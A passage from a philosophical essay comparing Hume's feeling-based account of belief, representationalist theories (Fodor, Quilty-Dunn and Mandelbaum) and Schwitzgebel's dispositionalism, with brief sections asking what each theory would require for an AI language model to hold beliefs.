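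Hume holds that, in the last step, an impression passes a share of its force, or vivacity, to any idea the mind associates with it. A portrait of an absent friend makes our idea of him livelier if it looks like him. Similarly, when Hume throws dry wood on a fire, the sight of the wood immediately makes him think of the flame growing, and this idea is livelier than any daydream about fire.

The portrait also raises a difficulty, because it enlivens our idea of the friend without making us believe that he is in the room. Hume observes that the picture has this effect only if we already believe that our friend has existed. Resemblance and nearness can apparently strengthen an existing belief. Jacovides reports, for example, that Hume thought pilgrims were more zealous believers after seeing Mecca or the Holy Land. But to form a new belief about something unobserved, we normally need a custom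 of finding one kind of thing with another, rather than extra vivacity from just any source.

### Degrees of belief and the marked die

Experience is often mixed, so Hume has to explain why we believe some things more firmly than others. In *Of the probability of chances*, he imagines a die with one figure on four of its faces and a different figure on the other two, and asks what someone about to throw it expects.

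Custom leads him to expect that the die will fall and come to rest with one face up. Nothing favours any particular face, so the impulse of his thought divides equally among the six. If we call the whole impulse 1, each face gets 1/6. (Hume gives no fractions, but they follow from what he says.) The person wants to know which figure will turn up, though, and several faces have the same figure. Their shares therefore reunite, which gives 4/6 for the common figure and 2/6 for the rare one. Both can't turn up at once, so the two impulses oppose each other, and the weaker cancels an equal part of the stronger:

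4/6 − 2/6 = 2/6 = 1/3

This remainder is the vivacity of the idea that the common figure will turn up, and for Hume the vivacity is the belief.

A credence in the modern sense would be 2/3. With two possible results and a credence *p* in the likelier one, Hume's subtraction leaves *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The same formula applies to his own examples. In *Of the probability of causes*, Hume supposes that nineteen of every twenty ships that sail come home, and each past voyage counts as one face of the die. The section *Of Probability* in the *Enquiry* describes a die with a thousand faces alike and one different.

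| Example | Cases for | Cases against | Credence | Remainder after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die with two figures | 4 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| A ship's safe return | 19 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Die with one odd face | 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| A bare majority of cases | 10,001 | 10,000 | 0.500025 | 0.00005 |

Both scales rank the examples in the same order, so it hardly matters which one we use when there are two possible results. With more than two, subtraction works less well. If a die has one figure on three faces, a second on two and a third on one, the first is the most likely to turn up, but subtracting the other three faces from its three would leave zero.

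The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the idea that degrees of belief are degrees of feeling. Hume admits that nobody could detect such a small difference in vivacity, yet we still judge that the side with 10,001 cases is more likely. He explains this by a general rule. We can feel that three guineas please us more than two, and we extend the pattern to larger sums, so we prefer a thousand guineas to 999 without feeling any difference between them. This is a sensible account of how people handle large numbers, but it means that someone can believe one thing slightly more than another because she has applied a rule, even though the two ideas feel the same.

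### What belief does

Hume also describes what belief is for. In *Of the influence of belief*, he considers two ways our minds could have been worse. If only impressions could move us to act, we would foresee a disaster and do nothing until it hurt us. If every idea could move us, we would never have a moment's peace, because we are always imagining good and bad things. Belief avoids both problems because an idea of something we take to be real affects us much as an impression would, though less strongly, while an idle fiction does not affect the will. For example, a sword pointed at Hume's chest gives him a stronger idea of pain than a glass of wine would, even if the wine happened to remind him of pain too.

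Passions affect belief in turn. A coward readily accepts every report of danger because his fear makes the idea of danger more vivid. A passion that would be painful in real life can be enjoyable in a tragedy, where Hume says it doesn't weigh on us in the same way.

Hume argues that because believed ideas act on us as impressions do, they must resemble impressions in force and vivacity. This inference is weak. A fire alarm and the smell of smoke can both make people leave a building, but they have little else in common. Hume's description of what belief does still seems right, and one can accept it without accepting that belief is a feeling. He says that belief makes ideas the "governing principles of all our actions", and someone could take that as the definition of belief.

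### Beliefs that nobody feels

The most obvious objection to Hume's definition is that it excludes standing beliefs, which people hold even when they aren't thinking about them. Harry has no lively idea of a plaid tie while he is thinking about lunch, so on this definition he stops believing that plaid ties are hideous until he next sees one. A person in dreamless sleep would also have no beliefs.

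In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey made a different objection, which applies even to beliefs a person is acting on: our firmest beliefs often come with hardly any feeling. Someone getting out of bed relies completely on the floor to hold her, but feels nothing in particular about whether it will. This objection seems to me more damaging to Hume, because on his account a floor that has never given way should produce the strongest habit and the liveliest idea. People feel most when they have some doubt, as when they step onto ice.

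Hume's best reply is that a belief can be firm without agitating us. In the passage on poetry, he says that we shouldn't measure the force of a mental action by how much it appears to stir us. But then we need another way to measure it, and the natural one is to look at what the person does, as Ramsey did with bets. Hume's observation of his own mind also gives little support to the view that belief is a feeling. When he sees a person's legs but something hides the rest, he immediately imagines the head and shoulders and believes they are there, and he reports no separate impression accompanying the idea. He meant this as evidence that the feeling is part of the idea and not an addition to it. As Jacovides points out, it is nearly as good a reason to doubt that every belief has a distinctive feeling.

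Some interpreters think Hume had a better theory than his definition suggests. In 1988 Stephen Everson proposed a functional reading, on which a perception's force and vivacity consist in what it does in the mind rather than how it feels. In 2002 Louis Loeb published a dispositional reading, on which Humean beliefs are steady dispositions that could persist while the believer thinks of something else. The Gifford Archives lecture *Hume's Analysis of Belief* describes Hume as the most celebrated defender of the view that beliefs are occurrences, but it also finds hints of a dispositional view in his sections on education and on the influence of belief.

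Marušić, however, argues in *Does Hume Hold a Dispositional Account of Belief?* that Hume did think beliefs are occurrences and had deep reasons for thinking so. Jacovides also rejects Kaveh Kamooneh's dispositional reading, because when Hume corrected himself he distinguished one feeling from another and never mentioned dispositions. Marušić and Jacovides are probably right about what Hume thought, but the dispositional version is still the better theory. It can allow that Harry has opinions about ties even at lunchtime, and Hume had already described the disposition it needs, which he called custom.

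### Counting felt beliefs

If beliefs are felt episodes, they are much easier to count, because each happens at a particular time and a person has time for only so many. Even at one a second, Cynthia would need more than 47 years of sixteen-hour days to feel each of her billion beliefs about beer once. On Hume's definition, she probably has one belief about the beer as she gets up from the couch, and had none a minute earlier.

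Hume has an argument against multiplying beliefs. He says that when many past experiences point the same way, they merge into a single livelier view, as repeated strokes of a pencil strengthen the colours of one figure without adding new figures. Many similar conclusions would only distract us and might be too numerous to grasp. Powell (2018), in *Locke, Hume, and Reid on the Objects of Belief*, notes that Hume also explicitly allows beliefs with no subject and predicate, so a belief doesn't have to correspond to a sentence. Cynthia's single idea of some bottles in the fridge door could therefore be one belief, even though we would need several sentences to describe it.

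This count leaves out nearly everything we ordinarily say people believe. Including custom would restore those beliefs, but custom doesn't divide into separate items. After years of opening her fridge, Cynthia is ready to expect beer, a cold shelf, a light that comes on and a door that closes. Hume's account doesn't settle whether that is one habit or four, or how many habits make the traveller stop at the river.

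### What could apply to a machine

When Hume calls the tendency to expect like effects from like causes an "instinct or mechanical tendency", he means something nature gave to human beings. He had no view about machines, but later writers have found his empiricist tradition useful for thinking about artificial networks. Cameron Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2024), for example, connects deep learning with empiricist accounts of how faculties such as memory and imagination turn experience into abstract knowledge.

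The causal half of Hume's theory can be stated without mentioning feeling, and much of it has a counterpart in a language model. The training text often puts "the capital of France" near "Paris", and the trained weights keep the resulting tendency, much as custom outlasts the experiences that produced it. A question in the context window then acts as the present cue, making "Paris" the most probable continuation. The model learned from words, but that difference is not decisive, since according to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Hume himself attributed more than half of our beliefs to hearing other people repeat things. A more important difference may be that ideas, for Hume, are copies of impressions, and it is unclear what would serve as impressions for a model trained only on text.

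We could also add up the probabilities of the different wordings of one answer, as Hume adds up the faces of the die that have the same figure. The total would still be only the chance that the model gives that answer in that context, and in the tourist's scene Marseille would have the highest total.

Hume observed that poets have repeated the names of Mars, Jupiter and Venus so often that these ideas come to mind easily, but nobody believes in them as a result. He therefore relies on feeling to distinguish a belief from a familiar association. We can't do the same with a language model unless we already know whether it feels anything. If belief is a feeling, a model without experiences has no beliefs, however reliable its habits are. Its claim to feel sure would be poor evidence either way, because it learned to produce those words from text by people who had such feelings.

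Someone who keeps only the causal half of Hume's account can set aside the question of experience, but must find another way to separate belief from mere association. The most promising place to look is what Hume says about belief's influence on action. The coding agent with the old folder listing may plan its next steps around finding the settings file in "config", whereas a model that writes "Lyon" for the quiz doesn't then use Lyon as the French capital when planning a trip there.

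## Belief as a stored representation

Representationalists can account for the standing beliefs that Hume's definition left out, without appealing to feeling. They say Harry believes at lunchtime that plaid ties are hideous because his mind still contains a representation with that content, which he treats as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representationalists differ over what representations are and what else belief requires. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with the view, thought representations were sentences in an internal language.

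### Sentences in the head

Fodor's internal language is known as the language of thought. Ludwig lists three claims that make up the theory in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of lecture slides from the Sorbonne. The first is that thinking takes place in a system of symbols that combine much as words do. The second is that to believe or desire something is to stand in a computational relation to one of the system's sentences. The third is that each belief is a separate item in a "belief box", from which it can affect the rest of a person's thinking.

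The "belief box" is a metaphor that Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981 and Fodor developed. Suppose Cynthia has an internal sentence that means "there is beer in the fridge". If the sentence is in her belief box, it leads her to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, but if it is in her desire box, it might lead her to go out and buy some. A "box" is therefore a way of using a sentence, and the sentences in it could be anywhere in the brain.

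Fodor's main argument was that thoughts seem to have reusable parts. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger, which is easy to explain if both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different order. Reusable parts would also explain how people can have thoughts that nobody has had before.

Stored sentences would also explain inference. If Cynthia has one sentence of the form "P" and another of the form "if P then Q", a mechanism that responds only to their form can add "Q", much as a calculator adds numbers without understanding them. A 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues suggests that people make such inferences without noticing. Participants read a sentence like "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then showed them a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This made them respond faster to an 8. Showing an 8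 did not speed up their response to a 3, which fits the rule, since it allows an inference only from 3 to 8. But association can also run in one direction, as Hume's custom does from the sight of water to the thought of drowning, so this result alone doesn't rule it out.

The theory works best for cases in which someone believes something under one description but not another. Lois Lane has two internal names for the same man, and a sentence can be in her belief box with the "Superman" name but not with the other. Pierre acquired one internal name for London, A, in France and another, B, in England. His sentences "A is pretty" and "B is not pretty" don't contradict each other in form, which would explain why he can't find the contradiction by logic alone.

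### Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's case

In 2018 the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defended a theory of this kind and argued against Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism. They argue that dispositions alone can't explain why people act. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to go to the fridge likewise needs a mental event to set it off, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. But people who share a belief don't seem to share any single kind of brain state, and if the underlying state is psychological, the obvious candidate is a representation. It is also hard to deny that beliefs are causes, because in inference, believing two things leads a person to believe a third.

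They also cite a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs were much faster, and made fewer mistakes, than people told to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although both instructions pick out the same 26 cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that someone with the negative instruction recognizes a spade as a spade and then has to translate this into "not a diamond and not a heart" before placing the card. A dispositionalist could say that one belief is a disposition to sort quickly and the other a disposition to sort slowly, but this redescribes the result without explaining it.

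Their own theory is a form of psychofunctionalism. To believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. We identify that relation through cognitive science, rather than common sense, by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. They think storage is fragmented, so one person can keep inconsistent beliefs in separate places. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On their account, he could keep all three beliefs because he didn't retrieve them together.

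Much of their evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), participants spent a long time on the dull task of turning knobs. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Those paid $1 later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas people who had lied for $1 had to either think badly of themselves or decide that the task had been fun.

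In another experiment, by Jack Brehm (1956), people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that this happens only when people have forgotten their first ranking, citing a 2001 study that found the effect in people with amnesia. They conclude that the reasoning behind the change is unconscious. However, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that some movement would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because a choice can reveal a preference that the first ranking measured imprecisely.

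Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use dissonance to explain one of Schwitzgebel's examples. A mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she harshly criticizes a friend whose child does smoke. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think she has stored both the belief that her son smokes and the belief that he doesn't. Talk of teenagers and marijuana activates both beliefs, the conflict between them makes her uncomfortable, and condemning her friend relieves the discomfort.

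Some of their other findings concern changes in how strongly people believe something. People become more confident of a claim just by thinking about it. In the "sleeper effect", a claim that someone rejected because it came from an unreliable source becomes more convincing over time, as the claim separates from the memory of its source. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it unclear why a disposition would grow stronger if nobody exercised it. But other dispositions can do this. A rubber band left in a drawer for years becomes more likely to snap, even if nobody stretches it. We would explain this by changes in the rubber, and they can fairly say that psychology needs a similar explanation for beliefs.

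These findings are good evidence that human beliefs depend on mental representations. They don't show that there is one representation for each belief, or that a belief is identical to the representation that explains it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would reply that if representations best explain how beliefs behave, we should conclude that beliefs consist of them. That is reasonable if "belief" refers to whatever mechanism is at work in human minds, but less so if it refers to something that creatures with quite different minds could share.

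### Four commitments and a way to count

In the 2026 chapter *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel attacks what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, which he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, an excerpt from the chapter, gives four commitments:

- Presence: in standard cases, believing something requires a representation with that very content somewhere in the mind.
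- Discreteness: apart from brief or rare exceptions, the representation is either there or not there, and never 23 per cent there.
- Kinematics: rational actions come from beliefs and desires that interact causally because of their specific contents, or because of features that correspond to those contents. Rational inferences come from beliefs in the same way.
- Specificity: each rational action or inference comes from activating certain beliefs and desires, as opposed to others with closely related contents.

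A critic wrote the list, but Mandelbaum said an earlier version was fair. He wanted to adjust only Kinematics and Specificity, partly because he thinks beliefs may be able to produce action without desires.

If the commitments are true, we can count a person's beliefs by counting the items in her belief box. Nadia has three beliefs about her evening if she stored three sentences about it, and one if she stored a single long one. How she heard the news doesn't affect the count, and neither do the 128 propositions. This is an advantage. Curry (2023) argues in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* that dispositionalism alone has no principled way to tell one belief from another. But stored items need a counting rule too. If Nadia's mind is fragmented and "the library is open" is stored in two fragments, we have to decide whether that is one belief or two.

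### Core and tacit beliefs

Cynthia can't store a separate sentence for every number of bottles that her fridge doesn't contain. Several representationalists noticed this problem, including Hartry Field in 1978, William Lycan in 1986 and Mark Crimmins in 1992. They distinguished core beliefs, which a person explicitly stores, from tacit beliefs, which she can quickly derive from them. Suppose Cynthia stores only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. She can quickly derive that there are fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on. Since she also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that the door is part of the fridge, she can derive that there is cheap beer in the fridge.

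Schwitzgebel objects that this gives up most of Presence. Even if Cynthia stored only 1 per cent of her billion beliefs about the beer, she would have 10 million representations for one trivial matter, so nearly all her beliefs must be tacit. Explicit storage, which representationalists describe as the standard case, then hardly ever occurs.

A representationalist could revise Presence, so that believing something requires only a stored representation from which it is "swiftly derivable". Schwitzgebel replies that this counts too much as belief. A reader who knows the rule for dividing by 3 can swiftly derive that 112 isn't divisible by 3, but before working this out she seems, in Audi's terms, only disposed to believe it. And since everything follows from a contradiction, anyone with two conflicting representations would arguably believe everything. The objection about contradictions seems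 less serious, because a representationalist can say that "derivable" means derivable by steps the person's mind would actually take, and a fragmented mind might never bring the two representations together. But this doesn't help with 112, because the reader's mind can take the necessary steps in a second or two.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept the more radical answer that people literally believe only what they have stored. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, can infer the second claim but doesn't yet believe it. They admit that a theory like theirs "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription", and think we should trust the science instead. This gives Cynthia a manageable number of beliefs. But it also means that a friend's honest report that Cynthia thinks there is beer in the fridge may be strictly false, because she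 has stored only something about Lucky Lager, and most people would give up the theory before they gave up that report.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could test the distinction. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that, other things being equal, people will confirm a stored belief faster than one they have to infer, though they allow that recalling an old password may take longer than inferring an obvious fact. Schwitzgebel doubts that response times could settle the matter. If Cynthia answers a question about beer faster than one about Lucky Lager, she may have stored only the belief about beer, or she may just have needed longer to read the brand name. Brain activity in areas associated with inference would be similarly ambiguous. He seems right that no existing evidence shows which of Cynthia's beliefs are core and which are tacit. But an experiment might, because psychologists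 often separate reading time from other delays by varying the wording across many questions.

### What sent Cynthia to the fridge

Schwitzgebel calls another of his objections the Problem of Causal Specification. Cynthia gets up from the couch for a beer. If Kinematics and Specificity are true, certain representations caused her to get up and others with nearly the same content didn't. The cause may have been "there's beer in the fridge", "there's Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", or "there's probably beer where my roommate usually puts it". There are about a billion candidates, and she seems to have believed all of them while she sat on the couch. So there must be an exact number of them that caused her to get up, such as 1, 37 or 814,406.

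Schwitzgebel thinks this is a pseudo-problem that only a mistaken theory could create. He imagines a "brain-o-scope" that reads off active representations. Suppose it shows that when Cynthia went to the fridge, her active representation was about the Lucky Lager in the door. It would be absurd, he says, to use that reading to correct someone who says she went because she believed there was beer in the fridge. In his view, her decision, like the First World War, has no single correct description of its cause.

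Part of the argument depends on there being a billion candidate beliefs. If Cynthia has stored only a few core beliefs, there are only a few candidates, and Schwitzgebel explicitly sets tacit belief aside when he presents the problem. A representationalist can therefore avoid the billion, but only by relying on the distinction between core and tacit beliefs.

It can also make sense to say that one stored item rather than another caused an action. If a program keeps the address of a file in two places, we could tell from a log which copy it read, even if both are correct and the result would have been the same. If human minds worked like that, the brain-o-scope's report would be true, and we could accept it without saying that the friend's ordinary explanation was wrong. The serious question is whether they do work like that. Cynthia's behaviour gives some clues, such as whether she reaches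 straight for the door or searches every shelf, but it is hard to see how these could ever identify one sentence.

### One map instead of many sentences

Some philosophers avoid the long list by comparing belief to a map. Lewis favoured this view in 1994, and David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson defended it in 1996. A map can carry a lot of information without a separate sentence for each fact. For example, a map that shows ten objects to scale fixes the 45 distances between pairs of them, though nobody wrote those distances down. Cynthia might have one map of her kitchen with the beer marked on it, and her billion beliefs would be different descriptions of what it shows. Lewis concluded that, if belief is like this, "beliefs" is a bogus plural like "the blues", a plural word that doesn't refer to several separate things.

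Schwitzgebel answers that the map would soon become very complicated. It would have to be blurred where Cynthia is unsure of the number of bottles, and it would need labels for the brand, the price and whatever else she knows about the beer. It would also imply things she doesn't believe. If three objects on the map form a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe this just because she has the map.

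He also doubts that anyone could use such a map all at once, because people can keep only a little in mind at a time. If Cynthia uses only part of it, we have to ask which part, and the Problem of Causal Specification returns. The same difficulty arises in deciding where the map ends. Cynthia also believes that there is ketchup in the fridge, that the fridge is near the kitchen table, that the table came from Ikea, and that the nearest Ikea is thirty miles west. If she has a separate map for each subject, she will have many maps with related contents. If the maps overlap, the same problem remains and the theory is more speculative. If she has only one map of everything, she uses it whenever she thinks about anything, and it no longer makes sense to say that she retrieves one belief and combines it with another.

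This is a good argument against combining maps with all four commitments. But a defender of maps can give up Specificity. A driver can use the part of a map around her even if there is no exact list of the facts she has taken from it. On this version, representations still guide what Cynthia does, but there is no definite number of beliefs in her head. This is probably the most plausible form of representationalism, although it loses the simple method of counting beliefs that made stored sentences attractive.

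### What an AI system would need

According to representationalism, an AI system believes something only if it has an internal item with the right content and uses it in the right way. Behaviour can be evidence that the system meets these conditions, but it isn't enough for belief. A chatbot that always answered "Paris" correctly but had no internal item representing Paris as the capital of France would not have that belief.

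Having a piece of text in its context window isn't enough for the coding agent to believe it. The line that places the settings file in "config" is the obvious candidate for a stored belief, but it would also be in the window if a user had pasted it in as an example of a mistake. To believe it, the agent would have to rely on the line when choosing which file to open, combine it with other information, and stop relying on it after learning that someone had moved the file. Representing a claim in internal activations isn't enough either. While a model writes "Lyon" for the quiz, its activations may well represent Lyon as the capital in some way without the model believing it, much as a person can suppose something without believing it.

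No one wrote sentences into the model's weights, so it is less clear what would count as a stored belief that Paris is the capital. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel argues that a liberal reading of the claim that beliefs are literally stored turns representationalism into dispositionalism. If a stored representation is just whatever makes the model respond as a believer would, then requiring one adds nothing to a test of the model's responses. A strict reading requires an identifiable item with that content, which researchers would have to look for in the model's weights and activations. Mandelbaum doesn't regard deep learning as a model of the human mind, but he credits Quilty-Dunn with the point that it is hard to know exactly what a deep learning network ends up representing.

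Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version would also require the stored representation to behave as human beliefs do. Their generalizations about belief include that contrary evidence causes discomfort and that people revise their beliefs to relieve it. If those generalizations define belief, an agent that calmly corrected its record as soon as it found the folder empty might not count as a believer, even though it responded properly to the evidence. It would be more sensible to treat them as facts about human believers, and to require only that a machine draw inferences from the representation, act on it and revise it in light of evidence.

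## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that Cynthia believes there is beer in her fridge because of what she tends to do, think and feel. Any mechanism could produce these tendencies, and it need not involve a stored item with the right content. Dispositionalists disagree about which tendencies matter, especially about whether tendencies to have conscious experiences do.

### From Ryle to Stalnaker

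The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic statement of this view in 1949. In his example, a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin says so without hesitation, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it. The person also skates warily, shudders, warns other skaters and imagines what might go wrong. Ryle called belief a "multi-track" disposition because it shows itself in many ways, unlike salt's tendency to dissolve in water, which shows itself in only one.

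People usually read Ryle as a behaviourist, someone who thinks talk about the mind is really talk about outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, finds Ryle's skating example more ambiguous, because it includes feelings and imagined disasters that nobody else can observe.

In 1984 Robert Stalnaker proposed that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something, he proposed, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Suppose Cynthia wants a beer. Walking to the fridge would get her one only if there is beer in it, so her readiness to walk there is part of believing that there is. If she instead wanted no alcohol in the house, the same belief would dispose her to go to the fridge and pour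 the beer away.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) classify theories like Stalnaker's as narrow dispositionalism because the theories don't mention conscious experience. Wide dispositionalism also includes dispositions to have experiences, and Schwitzgebel has defended a version of it since 2002.

### Matching a stereotype

A stereotype, in Schwitzgebel's sense, is a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, although a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions. The stereotype for being hot-tempered includes getting angry at small provocations and taking a long time to calm down after a fight.

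On this account, each belief has a dispositional stereotype, and to believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough. Behavioural dispositions lead to speech or action, phenomenal dispositions lead to conscious experiences, and cognitive dispositions lead to other mental states, such as a conclusion or a new desire. Cynthia's belief that there is beer in the fridge might include these:

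| Kind | If... | Cynthia will probably... |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | she wants a beer | go to the fridge |
| Behavioural | a thirsty guest arrives | offer one |
| Phenomenal | she opens the fridge and finds no beer | feel surprised |
| Phenomenal | she wonders what to drink | say "there's beer in the fridge" silently to herself |
| Cognitive | she wonders whether there is any alcohol in the house | conclude that there is |
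| Cognitive | she makes a shopping list | see no need to add beer |

Some dispositions are mixtures, such as a tendency to search the fridge anxiously if the beer seems to have run out. The list of dispositions has no end, and nobody needs to have drawn it up in advance. Probably no one has ever wondered how to recognize a person who believes that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, but we could easily think of some signs. Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* allows that scientists could also construct a stereotype instead of taking it from everyday psychology.

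No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even feeling sure that a sentence is true isn't quite enough, because a person may misunderstand the sentence or be deceiving herself. The more of the stereotype someone matches, and the more central the parts she matches, the more accurate it is to say that she has the belief. Which parts matter most depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but who isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can say that she believes it if we want to predict her score in a quiz on dates, but we probably shouldn't if we want to know what she understands about European settlement, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases.

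These dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, might tell a thirsty guest that he has none. His wish to keep the beer explains the denial, so he can still be said to believe there is beer in his fridge. Many ordinary generalizations have exceptions of this kind. Traffic in Los Angeles slows at about five on weekdays, but not on a holiday or when a snowstorm has closed the freeways.

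Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could list every acceptable excuse. As a rough guide, excusable failures occur only in narrow circumstances. Joe, who lied to his guest about having no beer, will go to the fridge and have one once the guest has left. If he had denied having any without lying or misunderstanding the question, we would expect him to act in other ways, too, like someone who thinks he has no beer. Excuses must have limits, because otherwise we could credit anyone with any belief and explain away all the evidence against it.

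Beliefs are therefore much like personality traits. To be extraverted is just to tend to enjoy parties, talk a lot, take the lead in groups and so on. Something in extraverts' brains presumably explains these tendencies, but it isn't what we mean by extraversion. Schwitzgebel (2012) sums up the idea in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*: "To have an attitude is, at root, to live a certain way."

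### Between believing and not believing

Personality traits often fit people only partly. Villia, one of Schwitzgebel's examples, is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, so neither "she is honest" nor "she isn't honest" describes her well. If beliefs are like traits, there should also be in-between cases of belief, where it isn't quite right to say that someone believes something or to deny it.

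Gradual forgetting produces many such cases. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, recalls knowing in college that the last name of his roommate's best friend was Guericke. At first he could produce the name easily, and later he could still pick it out from similar names, but less and less reliably until he forgot it completely. There was no precise moment when he lost the belief. A credence wouldn't describe the middle period well either, because he might have been very confident of the name with one prompt and had no idea with another. Mrs. T went through a similar period, when she could still say that McKinley was assassinated but could no longer conclude that he was dead.

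Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives another example, this one without memory loss. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the research on race and intelligence and finds the case for equality compelling. She argues for it often and sincerely. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when a white or Asian student does, and this bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

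Juliet is certain in a debate that the races are equally intelligent, but in the classroom she reacts as if this were false. A single intermediate level of confidence, such as 60 per cent, doesn't describe her. According to Schwitzgebel, once we have described how she tends to speak, reason, feel and act, there is no further question about what she really believes. Someone predicting which side she will take in a debate can fairly say she believes the races are equally intelligent, while a black student warning another about her class can fairly say she doesn't.

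If dispositionalism is right, such cases are almost inevitable. The dispositions in a stereotype usually occur together, which is why it is useful to talk about beliefs, but they don't have to. Habits can persist after someone changes their mind. Ben, for example, reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but drives towards it the next two mornings anyway. Dispositions can also develop at different times. If children gradually learn that objects continue to exist when nobody sees them, we should expect them to pass some fair tests of this belief much earlier than others.

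Schwitzgebel considers what other philosophers' accounts of similar cases would imply about Juliet. On the accounts of Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, she believes in equality, because belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls the automatic and habitual responses "alief". But automatic responses adjust to evidence too. Someone who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love" soon reacts to it differently, sometimes without further thought. Juliet's considered opinion may also owe much to her politics. On David Hunter's account, she would have the belief that her daily behaviour reflects, but this leaves out how she reasons about the question. On Darrell Rowbottom's account, her belief would shift with the situation, but then it is unclear what she believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about something else.

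On Brie Gertler's account, Juliet would have both beliefs, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say the same of the mother who denies that her son smokes marijuana. A dispositionalist has to disagree, because nobody can closely match the stereotypes of two contradictory beliefs at once, just as nobody can be both a typical extravert and a typical introvert. Schwitzgebel adds that "she believes both" makes sense only once we say in which respects she acts on each belief, which already describes her dispositions.

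Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think representationalists can explain these cases better. In their view, the half-forgotten name is still stored but has become hard to retrieve. Ben has stored the news about the bridge, but when he is half asleep he fails to retrieve it and acts on an old belief or habit instead. A man who feels in church that there must be a higher power, but doesn't defend religion in debates, has two conflicting beliefs. A dispositionalist who describes all three cases as partial matches misses the differences between them.

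Moore and Botterill are right that the causes differ, and anyone trying to help Ben or Juliet would need to know them. But Schwitzgebel leaves room for research into why someone's dispositions conflict. The two sides also disagree less than it might seem. Moore and Botterill accept that there may be no clear answer to what a person believes, and Schwitzgebel accepts that representationalists can say this, even though phrases like "belief box" suggest otherwise. In-between cases are good evidence that belief isn't all-or-nothing, but they give little reason to prefer dispositionalism to other theories that agree.

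### One profile, many descriptions

Dispositionalism has a simple answer to the puzzle of Cynthia's billion beliefs. She has one complicated profile of dispositions, which people can describe truly in many ways, such as "She believes there is beer in the fridge" or "She believes there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door." A billion such descriptions can be true without there being a billion separate things in her head. Schwitzgebel compares attributing a belief to sketching the outline of a complex figure, which people can do accurately in more or less detail.

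We already think of personality this way. A friend might accurately describe Cynthia as sociable, talkative, fond of parties and bad at being alone. These descriptions overlap, and nobody would expect to find out exactly how many traits she has.

Counting dispositions instead of beliefs has the same problem. Cynthia tends to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and she also tends to do so on weekdays, in the evening and when she is barefoot. Schwitzgebel sees no principled way to distinguish one broad disposition from a cluster of narrower ones.

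The account also helps with Audi's distinction between believing something and being disposed to believe it. Cynthia closely matches the stereotype for believing that her fridge holds fewer than 101 bottles. The reader who hasn't yet worked out that 112 isn't divisible by 3 matches only a small part of the stereotype for believing it. We don't have to decide exactly how close a match must be to count as belief.

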